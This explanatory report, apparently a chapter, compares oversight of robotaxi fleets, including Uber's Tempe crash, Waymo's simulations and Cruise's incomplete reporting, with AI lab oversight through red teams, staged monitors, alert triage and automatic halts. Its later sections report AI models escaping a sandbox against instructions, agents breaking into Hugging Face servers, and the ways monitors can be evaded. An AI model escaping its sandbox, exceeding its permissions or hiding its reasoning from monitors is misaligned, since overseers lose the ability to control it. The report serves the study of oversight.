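Uber stopped testing on all public roads the day after the crash and ordered internal and external reviews. By the time it resumed in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had also removed action suppression and allowed hard braking even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on, after Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on which braking command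 should take priority.

Investigators asked Uber what difference its software changes would have made. Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. This method, called counterfactual simulation, reruns a recorded event with something changed to see how it would have turned out. The new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

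This is good evidence that the new software could handle this event, but weaker evidence that it could handle others. Uber ran the test itself, after months of studying the same crash. The new version also contained several changes at once, so the replay can't show which mattered most. Not all of the improvement came from the crash investigation, because Uber had already planned some technical and operational changes before March 2018, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

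Volvo tested the simpler change of leaving its own safety systems on. It simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and direction, since small differences affected when the car would detect that she was on a collision course. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

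Volvo assumed in its simulation that the sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic for a dark road. When the simulated braking began, the car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could avoid or lessen a collision with a pedestrian. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, makes the result more believable. Thatcham drove the same model of car at the correct speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

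Uber put two people back in each car and renamed them "mission specialists". The one in the driver's seat now only watched the road and took over when necessary. The one in the passenger seat did the tagging and helped watch the road. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Any employee could now raise a safety concern and ask for testing to stop.

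Uber also greatly reduced the risk by testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. The company said that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms at those speeds, but this does not show that the car could have driven at 45 mph without braking for imaginary hazards.

### Whether earlier reports could have exposed the fault

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving, and Uber trained them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies. At an illustrative rate of one jaywalker per thousand trips, the cars would have met about 50 on this route alone, which suggests that Uber had chances to find the fault before it killed anyone.

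The NTSB found that Uber should have anticipated jaywalkers as a risk of testing in a city, but it does not say whether operators had tagged such encounters or whether engineers had looked at any tags. We can therefore only infer whether tags would have revealed the fault, and there are reasons to doubt that finding it that way would have been easy.

Many jaywalkers would have caused no visible problem. The software could often have predicted their path if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and others would have crossed well ahead of the car. The dangerous fault appeared when the classification kept changing, which the operator could not see from the driver's seat. A good operator would also have braked early, which would have prevented a collision but hidden whether the car would have stopped by itself. To find out, engineers would have had to replay the log without the operator's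 braking.

The tagging instructions may not have helped. Operators could tag cases where the software reacted wrongly to a situation "that should have been within its capacity". Uber had not designed the software to expect jaywalkers, so an operator who knew this might have considered a poor reaction to one normal. Operators could still have tagged the jaywalker as an outside event of interest, and they had a general duty to tag errors and near misses.

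Someone would then have had to pick out the important tags. Smart Cities Dive reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, wrote that operators had to take over every one to three miles. At that rate, one lap of the 11.2-mile Tempe route would produce roughly 4 to 11 takeovers. Engineers could easily miss a tag about a jaywalker among thousands of others unless they had a good way to sort them.

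Miller's complaints, which he emailed to senior executives and lawyers five days before the crash, suggest that Uber was slow to investigate even the incidents that people reported. He wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says* reports that a test car in Pittsburgh had driven onto a sidewalk, and that Miller said colleagues "essentially ignored" the incident for days until he raised it with other managers. He had also written a report on a near-crash in November 2017 and urged the team to investigate, but Packt Hub reports that he was told "incidents like that happen all of the time".

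These are one manager's claims, although The Information, which published the email, checked them with current and former employees. The NTSB's count seems less alarming. It lists 37 crashes and incidents in 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. But the NTSB counted only cars that were driving themselves at the time, while Miller may have counted all damage to the fleet. None of the incidents in these accounts involved a jaywalker.

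Earlier tags could plausibly have led Uber to the fault, but only if engineers had replayed the tagged events and managers had made time to fix what they found. Uber's engineers had designed the software without jaywalkers in mind, while its trainers were preparing operators to encounter them. Comparing the software design with the training would have revealed this gap more directly, without any tags.

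Miller had also suggested putting two people in every car, so that the driver could concentrate on the road. Uber did so when it resumed testing, nine months after the crash.

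## What safety drivers and remote staff add in robotaxi fleets

Crash counts leave out the crashes that safety drivers prevent, so to measure what a driver added, engineers have to estimate what the car would have done without the driver's intervention. They start from the disengagement, the switch from automated to manual driving, which either the driver or the system can trigger. The car's log covers the moments before and after the switch, so engineers can rerun the scene in simulation with the software still driving. Uber used this method, called counterfactual simulation, on the Tempe crash.

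Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, who worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, applied it to a full year of the company's testing in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020).

### From a disengagement to a simulated collision

Schwall and colleagues explain the method with a made-up case. A car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up. Engineers give the simulator the sensor recordings and the car's position and speed just before the takeover, then run the driving software from that point. In the simulation, the car slows much more than it did on the road.

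The engineers then check whether the simulated car overlaps with another road user in the recording. Here, the driver behind, who had no reason to brake in real life, runs into the simulated car. That collision is probably false, since a real driver would have reacted to a slowing car. So whenever two paths overlap, Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded path with a model of how people respond to an impending collision. The model includes a response time and limits on how hard a person can brake or swerve. If the vehicles still collide, the engineers estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

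The simulator has to predict only the few seconds after the takeover. Everything before that really happened, so the method is more realistic than inventing a whole scene.

### What Waymo's operators prevented

In 2019 Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with a trained operator behind the wheel. Between January 2019 and September 2020 they drove another 65,000 miles there with nobody in the driver's seat. Schwall and colleagues counted every contact with another object or person, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

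There were 20 real contacts, and another 27 disengagements led to a contact in simulation. The paper reports these as 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. Two of the real collisions happened after a takeover and would have been somewhat worse without it, so the paper counts them by their simulated outcome.

One real contact involved a driverless car. The cars with operators therefore had 19 contacts, and Waymo estimates that they would have had 46 without the operators, who thus prevented more than half. The operators did at least as well at preventing the worse collisions. Of the seven contacts in those miles that set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, or would have, five happened only in simulation.

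In several of these cases the software did nothing obviously wrong. One night a car driving in the wrong lane came towards a Waymo vehicle, and the operator took over and avoided a collision. In the simulation, which left out the operator's takeover, the Waymo vehicle braked to a complete stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph.

This is the best evidence here that safety drivers prevent crashes, but Waymo chose and managed these drivers carefully. They had good driving records and training in defensive driving, and Waymo enforced strict phone rules and monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues expect them to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers would.

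Useful takeovers were also rare, with operators preventing one contact per 226,000 miles. An operator who covered 100 miles a shift and worked 250 shifts a year would prevent one about every nine years. Fewer than one disengagement in a thousand led to a simulated contact, which implies at least 27,000 disengagements in the year. Most disengagements were unrelated to safety.

Records of takeovers can also help engineers improve the software later. In four of the simulated collisions, the Waymo car slowed to turn right where the lane had widened or split, and another driver tried to pass it on the right. An operator who met this once might not have seen it as a pattern, but engineers with four cases can recognize it and work on it. Waymo also adds disengagements to a library of scenarios for testing later software, so a takeover in one car can lead to improvements across the fleet.

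### How far the result depends on Waymo's simulator

The 27 prevented contacts are predictions from a proprietary model owned by Waymo, the company whose safety is in question. The model produces a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary a great deal. If the simulated drivers react faster than real ones, the model will miss some crashes that operators prevented and make Waymo's software look safer than it was, while slower reactions will overstate how much the operators prevented. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that errors can go either way. They describe the most serious events individually, with diagrams, so readers can judge whether the outcomes are plausible but can't rerun the simulations.

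To its credit, Waymo simulated each event with the software the car was running at the time. Engineers had already used the 2019 disengagements to improve later versions, so testing those versions on the same events would have overstated their performance. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash had this weakness.

No contact, real or simulated, was likely to cause severe injuries, but Schwall and colleagues note that 6.1 million miles is too little driving to estimate how often crashes that severe happen. The study supports the claim that good operators prevent minor and moderate collisions, though it can't show how many deaths they prevent.

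### Why California stopped collecting disengagement reports

For years California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report their disengagements annually. The reports gave the cause of each disengagement, the type of road and whether the driver or the system had initiated it. Companies also reported their mileage, so people ranked them by miles per disengagement.

That ranking was misleading. Suppose one company tests in quiet suburbs and tells its drivers to take over only when a collision looks likely. Another tests in a busy city centre and tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts. The second company will report far more disengagements, even if its software is just as good and its testing is safer. Publishing the counts also gives managers a reason to discourage takeovers. Sterz and colleagues raised the same worry about overseers who must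 justify every override.

The definition of a reportable disengagement was also unclear. The old rule covered failures of the technology and cases where safe operation required the driver to take over, which left companies to decide when a cautious takeover had been required. Schwall and colleagues at Waymo describe the rule as limited to certain safety-relevant disengagements. But the California Department of Motor Vehicles, in the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules, says companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. If the regulator and Waymo read the rule differently, the totals from different companies probably weren't comparable.

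A count of disengagements also doesn't show how well the driver took over. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 40 people in a simulator whose automation switched off at either 55 or 65 mph. Drivers left their lane unintentionally in 69 per cent of the takeovers. The average maximum drift from the centre of the lane was 3 feet at 55 mph and 6.5 feet at 65 mph. The sample was small, and the participants were not professional test drivers.

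The participants also remembered the takeover poorly. All but one described it as successful, meaning that they had stayed in their lane. Most had first steered and accelerated, and about a third of those later said they had braked. Half of the participants had not seen the warning icon on the central console. Anyone investigating a disengagement should therefore check the driver's account against the car's log.

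California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces new rules that drop disengagement reports. Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. They must also describe their safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, and supply operating data every month or quarter. The department can request details of particular incidents. It says the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety and that companies had argued for the narrower measure.

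The department is right about the counts, but the narrower rule could miss some of the most informative takeovers. In many of the collisions that Waymo's operators prevented, another driver had made a mistake and the Waymo car had not malfunctioned. Software that works as designed but predicts a pedestrian's path badly, as Uber's did, may not count as a "malfunction" either. Companies can still study these events privately, as Waymo did, but the state may never hear about them.

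### Remote staff and the questions they answer

Once the driver's seat is empty, human oversight comes mostly from remote assistance staff. They see the car's surroundings over a data link and help when its software can't clearly determine what to do. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports that about 70 of them are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. With about one person for every 43 cars, there are far too few staff to watch them all.

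The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Company Responses to RAO Letter* (2026) collects seven companies' replies to the US senator's questions about remote assistance operators, or RAOs. Waymo wrote that its agents answer questions sent by its cars, such as how to get around an obstacle, rather than monitoring the cars for trouble. The agents answer within seconds on average, but the software keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the question before they reply. Waymo said these requests "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance".

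This is because an answer that takes even a few seconds will come too late in most emergencies, and the network delays even an instant decision. The table combines information from the companies' letters with delays given in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, a tool so far used only in training | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from the Philippines |
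| Tesla | Give advice or change the car's path; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information and advice | Not disclosed |

Tesla's staff can take direct control only when the car is stopped or barely moving, so they can free a stuck car but can't prevent a high-speed crash. Aurora wrote that a lorry should stay safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for instance by leaving the motorway and stopping. All of these companies rely on software to handle emergencies.

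Robotaxis can work well with remote staff and no safety driver. Waymo reported that, over 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. The figure doesn't measure how many more crashes a safety driver would have prevented, or how much the remote staff contributed. No company would tell a senator how often its remote staff help, so outsiders can't estimate the value of those staff as they can for Waymo's 2019 operators.

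Remote staff can also make things worse. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The findings are preliminary and don't explain the agent's mistake.

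Markey's office pointed out that this car did not reject unsafe advice, although companies say their cars will. A car can reject advice that contradicts its sensor data, but it is most likely to request help when that data leaves it uncertain. The office also asked whether the agent had a US driving licence, since half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. That concern is weaker here because this agent was in Michigan.

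The wider problem came to light through Austin's school district, which had reported Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year. Its buses carry cameras that record such violations. Federal regulators opened an inquiry in October 2025. In December Waymo announced a recall to update the software in 3,067 cars, but the update did not end the problem, and the district reported further incidents on 12 and 14 January.

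### Tesla's in-car monitors

Tesla started its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with an employee in every car. This "safety monitor" had a kill switch, according to Electrek's *Tesla is trying to deceive investors*. The company began removing the monitors in January 2026, starting with "a few" cars (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin*, 2026). In April, it launched rides without monitors in Dallas and Houston (Tesla, *TSLA Q1 2026 Update*, 2026). By August, the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without them (Bonk, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026).

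*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported Tesla's claim in July that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised without a notable incident. That is too few miles to prove much. Waymo's 2019 tests with operators produced seven real or simulated contacts severe enough to deploy an airbag in 6.1 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about a 65 per cent chance of no such contacts in 380,000 miles. It would be more useful to know how many collisions the safety monitors had prevented before Tesla removed them.

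The fleet has grown since then. By the end of September it had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres (2 million miles) unsupervised, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, an article on Tesla's quarterly results. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, suspects that this includes cars not yet in service. NHTSA is considering a petition that accuses the cars of speeding in school zones. The petition is based on three social media videos. NHTSA itself has counted four incidents and no crashes. A monitor in the car could have noticed and reported such speeding, even when there was no emergency to stop.

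### What Cruise left out in October 2023

Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, whereas aviation's confidential reporting is voluntary. The order applies if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so companies must report a crash even if a human took over at the last second. It doesn't cover near misses. In 2023 companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA extended this to five days in 2025.

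On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Engineers from Exponent, a consultancy hired by Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. A person in the driver's seat would probably have known that someone was under the car and kept it still. Remote staff who wait until a car sends a request for help are badly placed to do that.

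By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for the company. Cruise met city, state and federal officials that day. Its staff planned to rely on a video of the whole event to show what happened, and they didn't mention the dragging aloud. The firm found that a poor internet connection interfered with the video in some meetings. The California DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned what happened next from another agency. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the full video.

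A bad connection can't explain why Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA under the crash-reporting order, or out of its follow-up ten days after the crash. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. Cruise later admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation.

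The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger of the cars and the company's misrepresentations. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. The company paid a $112,500 settlement to California's utilities regulator, a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

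Cruise could fix the software fairly quickly. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars for an update that would keep them stationary after a crash like this one, but by then it had lost its permits. Other robotaxi companies also needed the missing detail most, because their cars too have to decide whether to move after hitting someone. In its letter to the senator, Waymo says that its cars pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from an agent, but it doesn't explain how the software checks that nobody is underneath. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, it stopped in its lane almost at once, according to the NTSB. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb.

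## Noticing failures in AI labs: red teams, automated monitors and the people who read the alerts

A Waymo car contacts its remote staff when it can't work out what to do, but an AI agent rarely checks with anyone before doing something it shouldn't. A large lab also runs far more agents than its employees could watch. Labs therefore search for failures before they release a model, and they use other software to monitor the model at work and alert a person when something looks wrong.

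According to *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), an overseer who finds a failure may override the output, stop the system or call in someone who can change it, such as a developer. A test driver does much of this alone, but AI labs divide the work into four jobs, and software does one of them.

| Job | What comes in | What goes out | Takeover or diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
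| Red-teamer | A model, usually before release, and a list of harms to look for | Failures that developers can reproduce, and new tests built from them | Diagnosis |
| Monitor (software) | Agents' actions, written reasoning and internal activity | Alerts, ranked by severity | Noticing, which serves both; takeover if the monitor can also block or pause |
| Triage staff | Alerts | A decision on whether each alert is false, minor or serious, and who must hear of it | The start of diagnosis, on a takeover's deadline |
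| Holder of stop authority | A serious or unresolved alert | A halted run, session or service | Takeover |

Much of the public detail about these jobs comes from several documents OpenAI published in the second half of 2026, after its models escaped an internal test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Looking for failures before release

A red-teamer who sees a model misbehave isn't handling an emergency, so they can run the same test a hundred times, change one detail at a time and show the developers how to reproduce the failure. This starts the diagnosis and can happen before the failure has hurt anyone, but it doesn't protect anyone until the developers act on it.

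Models do some of this work too. OpenAI has groups of its strongest models try to reach the internet from the isolated environments where it trains other models, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safeguards. This task suits automation because a model either reaches the internet or doesn't, so nobody has to judge the result. OpenAI also brings in outside testers before it releases its most capable models.

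Testers mostly find the failures they think to look for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits that put a model under stress.

OpenAI found out how much its fixed tests could miss when it let some employees use a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which this model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the benchmark's public rules, which asked participants to post their results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment it was working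 in, and then posted its results publicly.

OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries, several of which set records. The leak did little harm, though closing the post would have come just as late if the model had posted passwords or a customer's data.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and then restored limited access. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that developers can't find every failure in a lab, because some appear only across the full range of real use. In Sheahan's method, reasoning models examine how users respond to detect and diagnose a model's failures. Ditz and colleagues also treat user reports as an important signal for overseers.

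### What the monitors read

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that work in stages. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass possible problems to larger and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available written reasoning and the order of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. By October the company had four automated layers in front of the human responders, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

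The investigators need to see the whole sequence of steps because each step in a long session can look acceptable even when together they lead to something nobody would have approved. A person who approves an agent's actions one at a time can miss the problem for the same reason.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers. Until the summer of 2026, the company concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on their main training runs, and didn't cover every run in which its models used tools. In August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a stronger model then in development, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

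Some monitors can also intervene before the user does. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an "auto-review" mode in its coding tool, Codex, in which another model examines any action that needs extra permissions before the agent carries it out, and then blocks it or asks the user to confirm. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue.

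OpenAI tested the long-running model's monitor by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, this tested a fix on failures the company had already studied. The replays were also imperfect because the model didn't always try the same actions again.

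### A million sessions, ten of them serious

Even an accurate monitor can bury its staff in false alerts. Suppose that a lab's models run a million sessions a day and that ten of these are serious, for example because the agent is stealing data. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the serious sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. (These figures are invented, as are the others in this example.)

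The monitor catches nine of the ten serious sessions. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 999,990 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. Of the 1,009 alerts, fewer than 1 per cent come from serious sessions. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the lab needs about 168 hours of staff time a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts, weekends included.

There are about 100,000 harmless sessions for every serious one, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would make most alerts false. For half of the alerts to be real, the rate would have to fall to about nine in a million, more than a hundred times lower.

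The work would also be hard to do well. Someone who checked 48 alerts a day would find about two real ones among the 240 checked in a five-day week. Drivers in simulators missed more hazards the longer they kept watch, even though they met hazards far more often than twice a week. Reviewers who have dismissed a hundred alerts in a row may well dismiss the next one too quickly.

Filtering in stages makes the job manageable. Suppose that a slower, more thorough monitor rereads the 1,009 flagged sessions before any person sees them, and keeps 90 per cent of the real cases but only 2 per cent of the false ones. Because this monitor reads only about a thousandth of the sessions, it could use a thousand times as much computing on each one as the first monitor does, and the lab's total computing bill would only double.

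| Arrangement | Serious sessions that reach staff, out of 10 | False alerts that reach staff | Share of alerts that are real | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| A thorough monitor rereads the alerts | 8.1 | 20 | 29% | 4.7 hours |
| The same, with a more sensitive monitor in front | 8.9 | 200 | 4% | 35 hours |

The thorough monitor cuts the staff's work by 97 per cent, but it also discards some real cases, so nearly two serious sessions a day now go unseen instead of one. The lab can catch most of these by making the cheap monitor more sensitive. In the last row, it catches 99 per cent of serious sessions but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Staff then see almost as many real cases as they did with one monitor, with about a fifth of the work.

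This calculation assumes that the thorough monitor is equally likely to miss any real case the initial monitor catches. In practice, it may do worst on subtle cases, which most need a second look. A model that has learned an unwanted behaviour in training may also repeat it in thousands of sessions. Staff who see those alerts grouped together can recognise the pattern sooner than staff who each see one.

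In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by AI models, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on reporting by Axios.

### Thirty minutes to clear a severe alert

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority, and the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Since August 2026, OpenAI has expected these teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They can also end the experiment.

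The rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants the run to continue. Before the rule, staff could more easily give a run the benefit of the doubt. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert about suspicious activity by agents and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The new rule covers cases where responders are unsure, but it can't do much about a responder who lets a run continue because they are sure that a real alert is false.

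Monitoring can also be slow. Half an hour to send the alert and another half-hour to check it add up to an hour, on top of any time the agent spent working before the monitor detected a problem. OpenAI's long-running model took only an hour to find the weakness that let it post to GitHub.

Pages to responders also have to be rare, so the highest priority has to be reserved for a handful of cases. The two-stage filter in the example sends staff about 28 alerts a day. Checking each one for ten minutes would take one person less than five hours a day. But if each alert paged three teams and took them the full half-hour, each team would spend 14 hours a day responding and would soon stop treating any alert as urgent.

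OpenAI wrote in August that it was building a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. Under the 30-minute rule alone, a run would continue if everyone slept through the page. By November the company had removed the wait for one kind of event. If a monitor finds that a model in the research environment has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically as it pages the security team.

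### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers a central system called Control Room, which tracks research jobs and can stop them. In November 2026 OpenAI said the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of a halt order, 日本時事新聞 reports. The halt works on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a way to stop their program. The delay arises because those servers briefly store their permission to run before checking it again, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

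OpenAI's design also stops research jobs on the leading models from producing output if Control Room itself breaks down. Summer Yue's agent, by contrast, carried on when her messages failed.

The 35 seconds start when a person or program gives the order. An incident two months earlier suggests how long it can take for that order to come. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training on a search task got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to the company's account, quoted in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026).

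About nine-tenths of that time passed after a person had opened the case. If the alert counted as severe, the responders overran their 30 minutes by two hours. The timeline doesn't separate the time they spent deciding from the time they spent shutting the run down. Control Room would have removed most of the delay if the run was hard to stop, but a faster halt would have made little difference if the staff were still working out what the alert meant.

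### Where the monitors fall short

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning depend on that reasoning being honest and complete. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that it doesn't always accurately reflect a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Rein notes, however, that current AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning.

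That could change as models improve, and a lab might not notice. A monitor may find nothing either because the models are behaving well or because they are hiding what they do. OpenAI therefore tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits samples of internal activity and has red teams try to defeat them. But an incident is recorded only if somebody notices it, so good results on recorded incidents are weak evidence that the monitors would catch the kinds that people have missed.

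Detectors that examine a model's internal activity are meant to rely less on what the model writes. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate this activity into text. But its interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, said in December 2026 that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside test by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research. They found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has patched the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this when Reuters published *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

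The people who read the alerts can fail for reasons other than fatigue. Ditz and colleagues treat human oversight as a possible target for attackers, who might, for instance, bribe or threaten an overseer or get a job as one. They add that a sufficiently powerful AI agent might try to evade oversight. Rein concludes that labs should treat whatever an agent writes as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display it as carefully as any other critical security system. Otherwise, staff may make careful decisions based on false information.

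### What is left for people once software does the stopping

If software raises the alert, rates it and halts the run, people no longer need to react quickly. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and costs little. Many AI training runs meet those conditions, since a lab that pauses one loses computing time and some progress. Stopping a service that customers rely on costs more.

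People still have to decide beforehand what the software should stop for. An automatic halt is worth making if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the chance that the alert is real, *H* is the harm a halt would prevent and *C* is the harm a needless halt would do. The single monitor in the example produces 111 false alerts for every real one, so a halt is worthwhile only if *H* is more than 111 times *C*. After the thorough monitor has filtered the alerts, *H* only has to be more than 2.5 times *C*. Better filtering therefore saves staff time and makes it reasonable to let software act alone in many more cases.

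No formula gives the value of *H*, so someone has to judge how bad it would be for an agent to copy a private dataset or spend an hour on the open internet, and whether anyone could undo it. Where the harm would be permanent, it may be right to let a monitor stop a run even if it raises many false alarms. The people who set these thresholds also have an interest in them, because a research team with a deadline loses time to each false alarm. The 30-minute rule involves the research team as well as the safety and security teams, so the people with most to lose from a pause share in the decision. They may also be the quickest to recognise a harmless oddity in their own experiment.

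Like Bainbridge's plant operators, the staff will be left with the cases the software couldn't settle. A triage team that sees 28 difficult alerts a day gets more practice than an operator who waits months for a fault. But if the software handles all the clear-cut serious cases, new staff may never learn from them what a serious case looks like. The lab could mix in past incidents as training cases, as long as staff know about this and respond to every alert as if it were real.

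Somebody also has to decide when a stopped run can restart. A program can halt a run before anyone has diagnosed the problem, but the people who restart it need to know what went wrong, because stopping a run doesn't show that it is safe to continue. After the September incident, OpenAI kept training and evaluation of its most capable models paused until 1 October, 11 days in all, while it looked for the cause. It also added blocks at two independent layers of its network controls. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during that pause, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Its guidelines for those documents cover how to investigate misbehaviour, as well as technical safeguards and operating practices.

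## The 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: warnings seen but not understood

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI restarted a set of hacking tests that a server failure had interrupted. Staff had repaired the server but hadn't found out why the AI agents taking the tests had attacked it. Within a day agents were back on the internet without permission. By 13 July they had broken into Hugging Face, run their own code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

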